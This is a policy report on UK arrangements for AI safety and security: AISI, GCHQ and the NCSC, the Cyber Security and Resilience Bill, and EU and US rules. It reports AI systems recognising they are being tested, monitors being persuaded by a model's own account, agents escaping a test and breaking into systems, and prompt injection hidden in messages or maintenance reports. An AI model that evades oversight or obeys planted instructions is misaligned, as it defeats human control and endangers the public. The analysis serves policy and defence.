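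The evidence on oversight is more worrying, if ai-monitor reports it correctly. About 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. An automatic monitor flagged about 100,000 records, and people looked at only about 50 of them. When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the model recognised that it was being tested in 85% of runs, despite the testers' attempts to disguise this. When it monitored another model, it missed 19% of known violations, and 51% when it could also read that model's written reasoning. Anthropic's own monitor had a similar weakness in the PyPI incident, when it accepted Mythos 5's account of its own actions. The companies increasingly rely on AI to supervise AI, and these results suggest that an AI supervisor can be too easily persuaded.

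The directors were right to stress their uncertainty. According to the primer, there are reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up, and people still choose the research priorities and judge the results. But waiting for certainty is risky because, as the directors told Burnham, clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only after it had begun.

AISI is also poorly placed to see such evidence early. The Star reported in May 2026 that AISI's researchers were not told how the leading models are trained, and companies can use a new model internally for months before releasing it. A company could therefore be well into the process the directors describe before AISI had a model to test.

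## What can an intelligence agency contribute to AI policy, and what are the objections?

AISI depends largely on what AI companies choose to show it. GCHQ can draw on the secret intelligence it gathers about the states and criminals who might attack or misuse AI systems. It also uses AI in its own work. Ministers therefore have good reason to ask for its advice, but critics object to its secrecy, its interest in other people's software flaws and its focus on enemies.

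### How GCHQ uses AI

In February 2021, GCHQ published *Pioneering a New National Security*, a paper on the ethics of AI. The paper gives examples of how software that finds patterns in data could help the agency. The software could detect grooming in chat-room messages, link several accounts to one offender, or sort seized images so that analysts see fewer of the disturbing ones. It could also trace money through long chains of payments to map a trafficking gang. GCHQ presented these as possibilities and did not reveal which of them it already used.

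In the paper, GCHQ promised "augmented intelligence", in which software collects material and marks what looks important, and an analyst decides what to do about it. Its specialists were especially wary of letting software make decisions based on predictions about a person's behaviour or motives. They saw cyber defence as a harder case, because a firewall that waited for someone to approve each decision would often act too late.

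Anne Keast-Butler, GCHQ's director, gave a more recent account of GCHQ's use of AI on 27 May 2026 in the agency's first annual lecture, which ThePrint published in full as *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026). She said GCHQ was embedding frontier AI deeper into its operations to improve its algorithms, translate foreign languages and find "needles in haystacks" faster. She also mentioned new partnerships with frontier AI labs. She did not name the labs or the models, or give figures for how often the software makes mistakes.

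Some of this secrecy is easy to justify. A hostile state that knew which model translated its messages could look for phrases the model gets wrong. It could also hide instructions in the messages, telling the model to leave something out of its summary. This attack, called prompt injection, is a particular danger for an intelligence agency because much of what it reads comes from people who want to mislead it.

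### Searching government software for flaws

More is public about the government's use of AI in cyber defence. In the first of its two pilots, staff from nine government organisations held weekly hackathons for a month to search the government's publicly available code for flaws. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the science and technology department, organised the hackathons with help from NCSC and AISI specialists.

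The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the teams worked. One team passed each collection of code through six AI agents in sequence, each of which checked and challenged the previous agent's work. In one case, an agent lowered its rating of a flaw after finding a backup mechanism. A team member then checked the results by hand. Another team ran ordinary scanning programs and then had a model investigate whether an attacker could combine several small weaknesses into a serious attack.

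The teams made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on the use of the models, or about £32 per finding:

13,000 ÷ 407 ≈ 32.

This excludes the cost of staff time, which was probably much larger. The centre found that agents reported possible flaws far faster than people could check them, and that the design of the process mattered more than the choice of model.

One critical flaw was in the code behind an important government online service. The code was on GitHub, a website where outsiders can comment on proposed changes. A comment written in a certain way would start an automatic process that copied part of the comment into its own settings and ran it. A stranger could therefore have run commands on the machine running that process and stolen the credentials needed to tamper with the code. As in SQL injection, the software treated a stranger's text as a command.

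*AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) reports that the two pilots produced 1,352 findings in 548 collections of code across 18 departments. The government says it has fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of them. It is spending another £24 million to extend the work.

The total is hard to interpret. Departments already knew about some of the first pilot's findings and had other protections in place. The government has not published a breakdown by severity, so outsiders can't tell whether most of the 1,352 were dangerous or trivial.

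The pilots also support using AI in defence more strongly than they support giving an intelligence agency a larger role. In the first pilot, civilian teams used private companies' models to search public code, and the published account mentions no secret intelligence.

### Cyber Shield

GCHQ is planning Cyber Shield, a national defence system in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses, and detect and contain break-ins, faster than people could. The NCSC first mentioned it in April 2026 and is developing it with the government's technology officials, according to Computer Weekly (2026). The Independent's *GCHQ draws up plans for world-first national AI cyber defence system* (2026) reports that GCHQ hopes to have it running within five years, covering critical infrastructure, airlines, telecoms firms and other large companies.

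The NCSC argues that Cyber Shield would help defenders respond faster. In a blog post quoted by The Record, it said attackers using AI can already cut the search for weaknesses from weeks to minutes. If a phone company's defences detected a malicious website, for example, Cyber Shield could block the site for every participating organisation before the attacker reached the next one. The NCSC plans to start with defenders in government and critical infrastructure and develop commercial versions later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*.

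The same speed would make mistakes more serious. If an agent wrongly blocked a website that pharmacies use to receive prescriptions, pharmacies across the country could lose access at once, even with no attacker involved. Cyber Shield therefore needs AI safety work as well as AI security work. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, the system's planned functions include checking that its own AI is safe and reliable.

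The NCSC admits that Cyber Shield faces "significant delivery challenges". A critic quoted by CPO Magazine points to the more basic problem of outdated government IT. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, found that nearly a third of government IT was outdated, and that half of the vulnerable systems had no fully funded plan for repair. Cyber Shield may still be a good idea, but AI agents can't fix systems that nobody knows exist, and the criticism suggests that listing old equipment and funding its replacement may do more good in the next year or two.

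### What an intelligence agency can add

AISI can measure what a model can do, but a civilian body would find it much harder to learn whether a particular group is trying to use that ability. If AISI found that a model could help someone disable a water pump, for instance, the government would want to know whether a hostile state had been studying British waterworks. GCHQ may be able to answer that, and its knowledge could help the government decide which dangers to deal with first.

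GCHQ staff also have long practice in thinking like attackers, because they look for flaws in other people's technology. This experience helps in designing tests, as when the NCSC reviewed the security of AISI's Zero Energy range. AISI can hire hackers from private companies, as it did for that range, but they may not know how a foreign intelligence service works.

An intelligence agency also has the advantage of secure buildings and vetted staff. A tester has to know the correct instructions for a weapon, which may be secret, to judge whether a model has given them. However, AISI already does some of this work in private with other parts of government, so it may need access to an agency's knowledge and facilities more than it needs the agency to run the tests.

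GCHQ's alliances are harder to replace. Its partnership with the US National Security Agency (NSA) is 80 years old, and staff of the two agencies work in each other's offices. If American analysts saw a hostile state stealing model weights, they could warn their British colleagues through channels both sides already trust. But the alliance did not stop the White House in September from asking American companies to withhold new models from AISI. It also excludes China, whose developers make many of the best models with public weights.

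Britain has a precedent for security specialists examining technology from a company that the government does not fully trust. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre tested the Chinese company's products for the UK telecoms market, to reduce the risk of using them in critical infrastructure. The NCSC led the government's dealings with the centre, and the NCSC's chief executive chaired the centre's Oversight Board, set up in 2014. A similar centre could examine foreign AI models before a power company used them. It would be better at finding security flaws than at predicting a model's behaviour.

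### MI5 and AI that escapes control

The intelligence agencies are now concerned with threats from AI itself as well as from people. In his annual speech in October 2025, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said the agencies had to consider the danger that AI systems acting by themselves "may evade human oversight and control". He said he was not predicting a Hollywood plot, but that it would be "reckless" to ignore the potential for harm. The Independent (2025) reported that British spies had begun work on the problem.

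McCallum distinguished this future risk from current threats. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that terrorists were already using AI for propaganda and to study targets, and that hostile states were using it to manipulate elections and improve their cyber attacks.

Loss of control is an AI safety problem, so MI5 was claiming an interest in AI safety as well as security. This is reasonable, because a system that broke into power stations would threaten national security whatever the cause. Nine months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, which made the warning seem less speculative.

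But an agency can be interested in a problem without being able to solve it. MI5's skills in recruiting informants and following suspects don't help much with finding out why a model disobeyed an instruction. For that, the agencies need researchers who can examine and retrain models, and most of those researchers work at AI companies, universities and AISI.

### Does secrecy make the science worse?

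Scientists find mistakes in one another's work by reading the methods and trying them. If GCHQ tested a model and told only ministers the result, outsiders could not check whether the test was sound. When AISI published its Zero Energy results, it admitted its mistake with the router, so readers could allow for it. A secret report might have contained the same mistake, with no way for ministers' other advisers to notice it.

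The usual reply is that some results are too dangerous to publish. A paper explaining how a model helped to make a nerve agent would help people who want to make one. The same argument applies to AISI, which keeps much of its work on chemical and biological weapons private. The NCSC also publishes some of its work on AI, including a blog post written with AISI on how defenders can use AI. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces the post.

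What a test covers is often a better reason for secrecy than who ran it. An agency could publish how many times it ran a test, how it judged success and how often the model succeeded, while keeping the dangerous answers secret. But an agency whose staff spend their careers protecting secrets may withhold more than it needs to. This is a good reason for a civilian body to lead the testing, with the agency contributing the parts that only it can.

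### Should GCHQ keep software flaws secret?

GCHQ can use a newly discovered software flaw for either defence or spying. The NCSC can tell the maker, who can fix it for everyone, or GCHQ can use the flaw to get into a target's computer until someone fixes it. GCHQ first published its procedure for making this choice in November 2018, in an announcement carried by WiredGov, *GCHQ and the NCSC publish the UK Equities Process*. The process gets its name from "equity", GCHQ's word for a flaw it knows about.

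Suppose a GCHQ researcher finds a flaw in a router that both a hostile foreign ministry and thousands of British homes use. The case goes first to the Equities Technical Panel, a group of experts from across the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC. The GCHQ Equity Board can then consider it. Its chair is a senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC, and other departments send representatives when needed. The board can refer a difficult case to the NCSC's chief executive, who takes advice from the Equities Oversight Committee, according to Tech Monitor. The chief executive also chairs that committee, which checks that the process works properly.

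The officials consider whether the flaw can be fixed, how valuable it would be for intelligence, and how likely someone else is to find it. The decision depends on whether keeping the flaw secret has a "clear and overriding" national security benefit, according to *The Equities Process* by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees the agencies' use of their powers to intercept communications and hack equipment. If GCHQ keeps the flaw secret, it must review the decision within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence appears, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

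The UK's vulnerability equities process gives the defensive side a strong position, because the head of the NCSC normally makes the final decision. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, and SecurityWeek noted at the time that a committee had heard of "unresolved tensions" arising from this. Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* welcomed the publication but objected that almost all the decision-makers seemed to come from the intelligence agencies. It said industry and non-governmental organisations should be represented too.

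Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, thought it naive to expect the agencies to disclose everything. Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* reports that he also argued that separating the NCSC from GCHQ would make matters worse. The other agencies would still look for flaws, but the NCSC would see fewer of them and have less say in what happened to them. This is a good argument for giving the NCSC a vote, but a less persuasive one for keeping it inside GCHQ, because a law could give an independent NCSC the same vote.

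The United States separates security advice from spying more than Britain does. CISA, a civilian agency, advises companies and civilian departments on cyber security. The NSA, GCHQ's American counterpart, set up an AI Security Center in 2023 that works mainly on protecting AI used in national security systems and the defence industry. An American hospital can therefore get advice from an agency that does no spying, while a British one gets it from part of GCHQ. Hospitals may find the American arrangement easier to trust, although the British one makes it easier to pass on what spies learn.

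AI weakens the case for keeping flaws secret. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that somebody else finds the router's flaw. By the time of GCHQ's twelve-month review, the risk is still only 5%. If AI tools raised the chance to 5% a month, the risk over the same period would be

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 0.46, or 46%.

A yearly review would then be much too slow. GCHQ could review its decisions every month or disclose more flaws at the start.

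The process covers flaws in "technology", which is broad enough to include weaknesses in AI models. Keeping these weaknesses secret is awkward, because an attack on one company's model often works on others. If GCHQ saved a prompt injection for use against a foreign ministry's assistant, a British hospital's assistant might be vulnerable to the same attack. A company that let Cyber Shield's agents search its systems would likewise want to know whether GCHQ might keep any of the flaws they found for its own use.

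### Harms that have no enemy

An agency that looks for enemies may overlook harms that nobody intends. If a model gives worse medical advice to older patients, for example, there is no attack to detect. Giving GCHQ more influence over AI policy could therefore draw money and attention towards stopping spies and hackers, even if ordinary errors harm more people.

GCHQ is aware of such harms in its own systems. Its 2021 paper explains that bias can enter through unrepresentative training data, a designer's choice of what to measure, or how people use the results. Its example is speech and face recognition software that works badly for large parts of society.

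These errors matter a great deal when an agency searches for needles in haystacks. Suppose software scans 10 million messages, of which 100 concern a real plot. It correctly flags 99 of those, and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest. The number of false alarms is

(10,000,000 − 100) × 0.001 ≈ 10,000.

In that case, only about 1 in 100 flagged messages has anything to do with a plot, even though the software is right about 99.9% of the messages it processes. If its error rate is three times as high for one dialect, innocent people who speak that dialect are three times as likely to come to an analyst's attention. GCHQ's promise of human review is valuable because an analyst can reject a false alarm. But the analyst has to read the innocent person's message to do so, and may pay less attention after a hundred false alarms.

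The best reply to the broader objection is that GCHQ doesn't have to deal with every harm from AI. This is a fair defence as long as another public body handles the other harms, but it is less reassuring now that AISI has dropped bias as a priority. That work should go to a body with the money and expertise to do it, not to GCHQ, because making an intelligence agency responsible for the fairness of benefits software would suit neither the agency nor the claimants.

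### Who checks GCHQ?

GCHQ can intercept communications only with a warrant that a Secretary of State has authorised and an independent Judicial Commissioner has approved. The interception must be necessary for a purpose such as national security. It must also be proportionate, which means that no less intrusive method would work and that the need outweighs the effect on people's rights. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) oversees how GCHQ uses its powers, with help from a panel of technology experts.

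According to the GCHQ paper, the agency assesses the effect on privacy when it uses operational data, such as intercepted messages, to train or test AI software, and again when it applies the software to such data. IPCO can audit both assessments. Separate assessments are useful because it could be proportionate to search a set of messages for one suspect but not to keep them for years as training data.

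Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of MPs and peers, oversees GCHQ's operations, policy, spending and administration. It can see secret material that other committees cannot, but it takes much of its evidence in private, and the government can remove sensitive passages from its reports. People who think GCHQ has acted unlawfully against them can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. The Information Commissioner's Office deals with data protection.

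On paper, GCHQ faces stricter checks than AISI, which has no commissioner examining its work. But GCHQ needs them more, because it can intercept people's messages, which AISI can't do. The checks are strongest where GCHQ intrudes on people's privacy. If it gave ministers a badly reasoned assessment of the danger from AI agents, it wouldn't need a warrant and no judge would review the assessment. The Intelligence and Security Committee could investigate, but the public might never see enough of the evidence to judge who was right.

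about:intel raised a more basic concern about the 2021 paper. It welcomed GCHQ's openness but worried that the agency had put ethics ahead of human rights. An organisation can write its own ethical principles and change them later, while a person can ask a court or tribunal to enforce a legal right. GCHQ replied to part of this in advance, since its paper says that the Human Rights Act applies to its work and that its privacy assessments are open to audit. However, someone whose message was wrongly flagged by a model is unlikely ever to find out, and so will probably never complain. For these cases, the public depends on IPCO's inspectors knowing enough about AI to ask how often the software is wrong, and about whom.

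## What laws and rules does each problem need?

An electricity company might use an AI agent to run its local network. The agent reads sensors and maintenance reports, and can switch cables on and off faster than an engineer. One January evening, it cuts power to a district of 30,000 homes for no good reason.

The agent may have mistaken a broken sensor's reading for a sign that a cable was overheating. It may have read a maintenance report in which an attacker had hidden an instruction to shut down the district's substation. Or a criminal may have used another AI system to find a flaw in the company's remote-access software, taken over the agent's account and ordered the shutdown. The homes lose power in each case, but UK law deals with some of these causes much better than others.

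### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Type of problem | What could prevent it | What helps afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent misjudged | AI safety | Testing with broken sensors, and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable | Monitoring, and reports of near misses |
| It read a planted instruction | AI security | Limits on what the agent can do, and checks on suppliers | A breach report, so that other companies can look for the same text |
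| A criminal hijacked it using another AI | Misuse of the criminal's AI, and a cyber security failure at the company | Safeguards on the criminal's AI, and faster repair of the company's software | A breach report and a criminal investigation |

Even if the company vetted every supplier and encrypted every connection, the agent would still misread the broken sensor. The company could also test the agent on thousands of sensor faults and never include a report written by an attacker. The threat of prison can't improve the agent's judgement, though it may deter a hijacker.

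Some measures help with all three causes. For example, the company could require an engineer to approve any disconnection of more than 1,000 homes. This would slow the agent down when a cable really was overheating. It would also fail if the criminal had taken over the engineer's account too.

Stronger defences for likely victims matter most for misuse, because the victim has no control over the criminal's AI. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Narayan, the AI minister, said a central monitoring service had helped cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. An attacker whose AI can exploit a new flaw within a day still has a week to use it, down from seven weeks.

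### What is a safety case?

The table's "evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable" can be a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries have since adopted them.

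A safety case for the electricity company's agent would begin with a claim, for example, that the agent will wrongly disconnect homes no more than once in every 10,000 decisions. The company would support this claim with evidence, perhaps from a simulation of its network. It would also need an argument that success in the simulation is a good reason to expect success on the real network.

Suppose the agent makes no wrongful disconnections in *n* simulated decisions. If its true error rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of such a clean result would be 0.9999^*n*. For 30,000 decisions, that is

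0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05.

So 30,000 decisions without an error would be fairly strong evidence that the agent meets the target, because an agent that only just met it would do this well about 5% of the time. But the calculation assumes the simulated decisions are typical of real ones. If the simulation contains no broken sensors, the tests don't cover what happened that January evening, however many are run.

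AI developers and AISI have begun to write safety cases for frontier models, but Feakins and colleagues, who work in the older field of safety engineering, find important weaknesses in them. Many rely on tests that found no dangerous behaviour in the finished model to show that it is safe to release. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and the tests at the end only add to the evidence. Developers should also maintain a safety case after release, until the system goes out of use. Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI template for going straight from evidence to claim, without an argument to connect them.

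They acknowledge that a safety case can become "paper safety", a document written to justify a decision already made. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. His worry is reasonable, since a company that wants to launch a product has a motive to write a persuasive case for it. An independent reviewer who can reject the case would reduce this danger.

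The electricity company is better placed than the model's developer to write a safety case, because it knows exactly where the agent will work. But it probably can't inspect how the developer trained the model. A convincing case would therefore need information from both, and a rule that applied only to the electricity company could leave it unable to get what it needed from the developer.

### What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would change

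The UK law most relevant to the power cut is the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the NIS Regulations). They require organisations that provide essential services, such as electricity, drinking water, transport and health care, to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect the computer systems those services rely on.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which isn't law yet, would update these regulations. The government introduced it in the Commons on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords will consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

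The Bill would extend the regulations to medium and large companies that manage other organisations' IT, and to many data centres. According to Foot Anstey's *Cyber Security & Resilience Bill*, a data centre would be covered if its computers can draw at least 1 megawatt of power, or 10 megawatts if it serves only its owner. The Bill would also cover companies that control the electricity use of smart appliances, such as car chargers, if they can control 300 megawatts or more. At 7 kilowatts per charger, that is about 43,000 chargers:

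300,000 ÷ 7 ≈ 43,000.

A company whose agent controlled 40,000 chargers would therefore fall below the threshold, although a mistake by that agent could still cause trouble for the local network.

Regulators could also designate a supplier as critical, which would bring it under the rules. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* gives the example of a company that analysed medical samples for the NHS. A cyber attack on the company in June 2024 led to more than 11,000 postponed appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) reports that late amendments would let ministers restrict technology suppliers they consider risky.

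Organisations must currently report an incident only if it significantly disrupts their service. Under the Bill they would also have to report breaches that could do so, for example when hackers have entered a hospital's systems but have not yet locked the staff out. They would have to send a first notification within 24 hours of learning of the incident and a fuller report within 72 hours.

The maximum fine would rise to bring it into line with comparable laws. Under data protection law, for example, a regulator can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Ministers could also order companies or regulators to act against an imminent threat to national security.

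The UK government estimates that the Bill would cost less than £150 million a year, and that cyber attacks cost British businesses £14.7 billion a year. On these figures, it would pay for itself by preventing about 1% of the losses:

150 ÷ 14,700 ≈ 0.01.

But the losses come from the whole economy, while the Bill covers only part of it, so the Bill would have to prevent a larger share of the losses in the sectors it covers.

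Most of the new duties will not start when the Bill becomes law. The reporting rules and the rules for data centres, suppliers and IT companies depend on further regulations, which the government will write after consulting industry. If the power cut happened in January 2027, the company would almost certainly still be under the 2018 rules.

### Who reports the power cut, and who investigates?

Once the new reporting rules are in force, the electricity company would have to report the power cut if it was serious enough, whatever its cause. It would report to the energy department and to Ofgem, the energy regulator. The NCSC would be told at the same time. The first notification would only have to identify the company, the service and the incident. The fuller report would cover what happened and its consequences, as far as the company knows them.

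The NIS Regulations take an "all-hazards" approach, so the duty to report covers equipment failure and human error as well as hacking. An agent misreading a sensor is not quite equipment failure or human error, but it would be odd to exclude it. Covering all causes is also useful because the company may need weeks to find out whether its agent misjudged the situation or followed a hidden instruction. If it had to report only attacks, it could stay silent until it was sure there had been one.

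The 24 hours begin only when the company becomes aware of the incident. A company will easily notice an incident that cuts power to 30,000 homes, but others are harder to detect. An OpenAI agent that entered the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, went undetected and undisclosed for months, according to Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks. She told Muncaster that mandatory reporting must come with monitoring of what agents do as they run, which is a sound point even though her company sells security products.

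**If the agent made a mistake,** Ofgem and the energy department would investigate. They know how electricity networks should work, but they may not have anyone who can work out why a language model relied on a broken sensor. AISI has such people, but the company would have no duty to tell AISI anything.

In evidence to Parliament that January, PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in AI development, pointed out this gap. It argued that regulators classify incidents by their effects, such as how many people lost power and for how long. They may therefore not notice that the same model has failed in the same way at a water company. It proposed that organisations report any significant involvement of machine learning in an incident, and that the NCSC pass technical details to AISI within 72 hours. This seems a cheap and sensible change whether or not one supports a pause. The UK also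 has no general law requiring the company to produce a safety case for the agent, or requiring the model's developer to help investigate.

**If the agent read a planted instruction,** the NCSC would have much more to do. It could examine the maintenance report and warn other companies that use the same contractor. The police could look for the attacker, who has probably committed an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 even without logging in to the company's network. Ofgem could ask whether the company took "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect the agent. The law lacks detail here, because the UK's code on securing AI is voluntary and "appropriate and proportionate" does not specify how much an agent should be able to do after reading untrusted text.

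**If a criminal hijacked the agent,** existing law is strongest. The NCSC would help the company remove the intruder, and the police would investigate, though a foreign criminal may never face a British court. Under the Computer Misuse Act, the maximum sentence for deliberately or recklessly causing serious disruption to energy supplies through unauthorised acts on a computer is 14 years in prison, or life if the act seriously endangers people's lives.

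UK law also doesn't specifically require the developer of the AI the criminal used to prevent it from helping hackers, or to tell anyone when criminals have got round its safeguards. In September 2026 ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026).

Whatever the cause, the company might not tell the households, because the Bill's duty to inform affected customers applies to data centres and to digital and managed service providers. A regulator could tell the public if this would help to manage the incident or prevent another, according to Hogan Lovells' *The UK's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

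Customers may find it hard to tell a genuine warning to change their passwords from a fraudulent one. In a survey for the email company Exclaimer, reported by Business Quarter, 46% of British adults said they had questioned whether a message they received was genuine.

### Can a cyber security law carry a safety duty?

On 12 October 2026 the government said it would consider using the Bill and the rules around it to deal with loss of control, and how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes Narayan as saying it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major attack like Australia's.

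A week later the government tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Later regulations would set out the details, after consultation.

The Bill suits part of this job because it already provides for regulators, inspections, reporting deadlines and an all-hazards approach. An AI agent that escapes its limits and shuts down a substation disrupts an essential service just as a hacker would. Writing a separate law for such cases could take years, and the company would then have to decide which law applied before it knew what had happened.

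But the Bill is poorly suited to AI safety more broadly, because it protects services by protecting the computer systems they rely on. The hospital assistant that missed urgent cases among older patients did not disrupt any computer systems, so the hospital would have had nothing to report. Parliament would have to define "incident" much more widely for the Bill to require hospitals to report such errors, and medical regulators would be better qualified to judge them.

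The duty may also fall on the wrong organisation. The electricity company can limit what its agent does, but only the developer can retrain the model. The October amendment could address this by treating AI developers as critical suppliers. Smith explains that this could happen if an energy company or data centre used a developer's model, even one whose weights are public. She objects that the government introduced such a broad power at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left little time to examine it.

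This is a strong objection. A power to inspect and test models may be justified, but its limits ought to be in the Act, because Parliament has less control over details that ministers add later. Baker similarly told Muncaster that the success of mandatory reporting will depend on whom it covers and how it defines an incident. If a near miss includes every bad action that an agent suggests and an engineer rejects, the electricity company might send hundreds of reports a week. If it includes only occasions when the power nearly failed, AISI might never learn about the broken sensors.

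PauseAI UK considers the lack of rules about shutting AI systems down the most important gap. It said that nothing in the Bill required companies to be able to disable an AI system or to manage without it. In the power-cut example, if the company no longer has enough engineers to run the network by hand, it may keep a hijacked or faulty agent running because the alternative is a wider blackout. A duty to keep a working fallback would help whether the cause was an attacker or the agent's own behaviour, so it is one safety duty that fits well in a law about resilience.

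*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, tabled in the UK Parliament, proposed "last-resort" powers for ministers in an AI emergency. It lists hostile use of AI and the development of AI that could escape human oversight as separate causes to report on. This is a good way to draft such a law because ministers could act on either cause without treating the two as the same.

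These laws may be harder to enforce than to draft. In his speech on the October plans, Narayan recalled that Britain's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the government created an inspectorate. The Bill relies on twelve regulators, few of which were set up to examine AI models. Responsibility within government is also divided. When the government broke up the science and technology department in July 2026, AI went to the Cabinet Office and cyber security to the culture department, according to Pinsent Masons. James Morris, who heads the cyber think tank CSBR, warned that the move could delay the Bill and that cyber regulation could lose focus. An investigation of the power cut would involve the Cabinet Office, the culture department and the energy department.

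The Bill's new rules do not cover the government's own services. After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, the prime minister promised an amendment committing the government to review whether to include them. A review is a modest response, given that the department could lose its online services for days and still not have the duties that apply to a water company.

### Four guardrails and a "Manchester Compact"

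On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham called for international agreement on four "guardrails" for AI. As the Prime Minister's Office sets them out, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good, which includes keeping it from people who would misuse it.

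The guardrails deal mainly with AI safety and misuse, and do not mention protecting AI systems from attack or model weights from theft. This is surprising, because a developer could follow all four and still have its model stolen by someone who ignores them. The first guardrail arguably covers attacks indirectly, since a hijacked agent isn't doing what people want, but negotiators usually get less from an implied commitment than from an explicit one.

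Burnham wants the G20 group of major economies to adopt the guardrails as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The group includes the United States and China, whose companies make nearly all the leading models. But G20 agreements are usually political promises that no court can enforce, so the Compact would do little about the power cut unless countries also changed their own laws. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Standards that specified what a developer must report, and how soon, could make the second guardrail much more useful.

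The £500 million in the November Budget comes on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. It could reduce the risk from all three causes of the power cut without creating new duties. The money for schools, hospitals and councils is probably most useful against misuse, because they are often victims and can rarely afford specialist staff. The government is due to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December, which it describes as a "generational upgrade" to the country's defences. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI, which may help with the division of responsibility between departments.

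### How the EU and the United States differ

The European Union's AI Act puts safety and security duties in one law. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test their models, including by attacking them, and to reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers must also protect the models and the computers that run them from cyber attack. These duties have applied since August 2025, although developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since August 2026.

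A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps developers show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter covers both loss of control and the theft of model weights. It also asks developers to explain why a model's remaining risks are acceptable, which is close to asking for a safety case.

The Act also has rules for particular uses. It treats AI that serves as a safety component in electricity supply as high-risk, so an EU company in the same position as the British one would have to assign competent people to oversee the agent. These rules were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them for such uses until as late as December 2027. EU countries must also apply a revised product liability law from 9 December 2026. Singhal notes that the law treats AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers, which should make it easier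 for people to claim compensation from providers for harm.

The EU's approach would leave fewer gaps after the power cut, because the model's developer would also have duties. But Singhal argues that the Act's duties for frontier models focus too much on the model, when safety depends on everyone who builds and uses the system. That criticism applies less to the high-risk rules, which also cover the electricity company.

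Regulation might also delay access to new models. Research cited by Smith found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The gap between the UK and the EU is small, and Britain has no general AI law that could explain its delays. The figures are therefore weak evidence about what the October amendment would do, although a company facing a new inspection power might well hesitate.

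The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. In June 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

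Export controls can stop access to a dangerous model within days, and the British government currently has no comparable way to do this. But developers can't easily plan for them, because no law defines in advance what makes a model acceptable. Export controls are also better suited to misuse and threats from other countries than to everyday safety. For example, they wouldn't show whether an American electricity company's agent could cope with a broken sensor.

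Some American states have gone further. California requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. According to Singhal, the state also counts a model's deception of its developer as a "critical safety incident" if it happens outside testing and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. British law has no clear place for this kind of AI safety incident, because a model could deceive its developer without disrupting the electricity supply.

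### When openness helps both researchers and attackers

Suppose the investigators find that the agent misjudged, and that it disconnects a district whenever a certain type of sensor gets stuck at its highest reading. Publishing this would help, because other electricity companies could check their own agents and university researchers could look for similar faults that the investigators had missed.

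But an attacker could read the same report and learn exactly which sensor reading turns off the lights. If they could send the agent a false reading, they could use the explanation of a safety failure to carry out a security attack.

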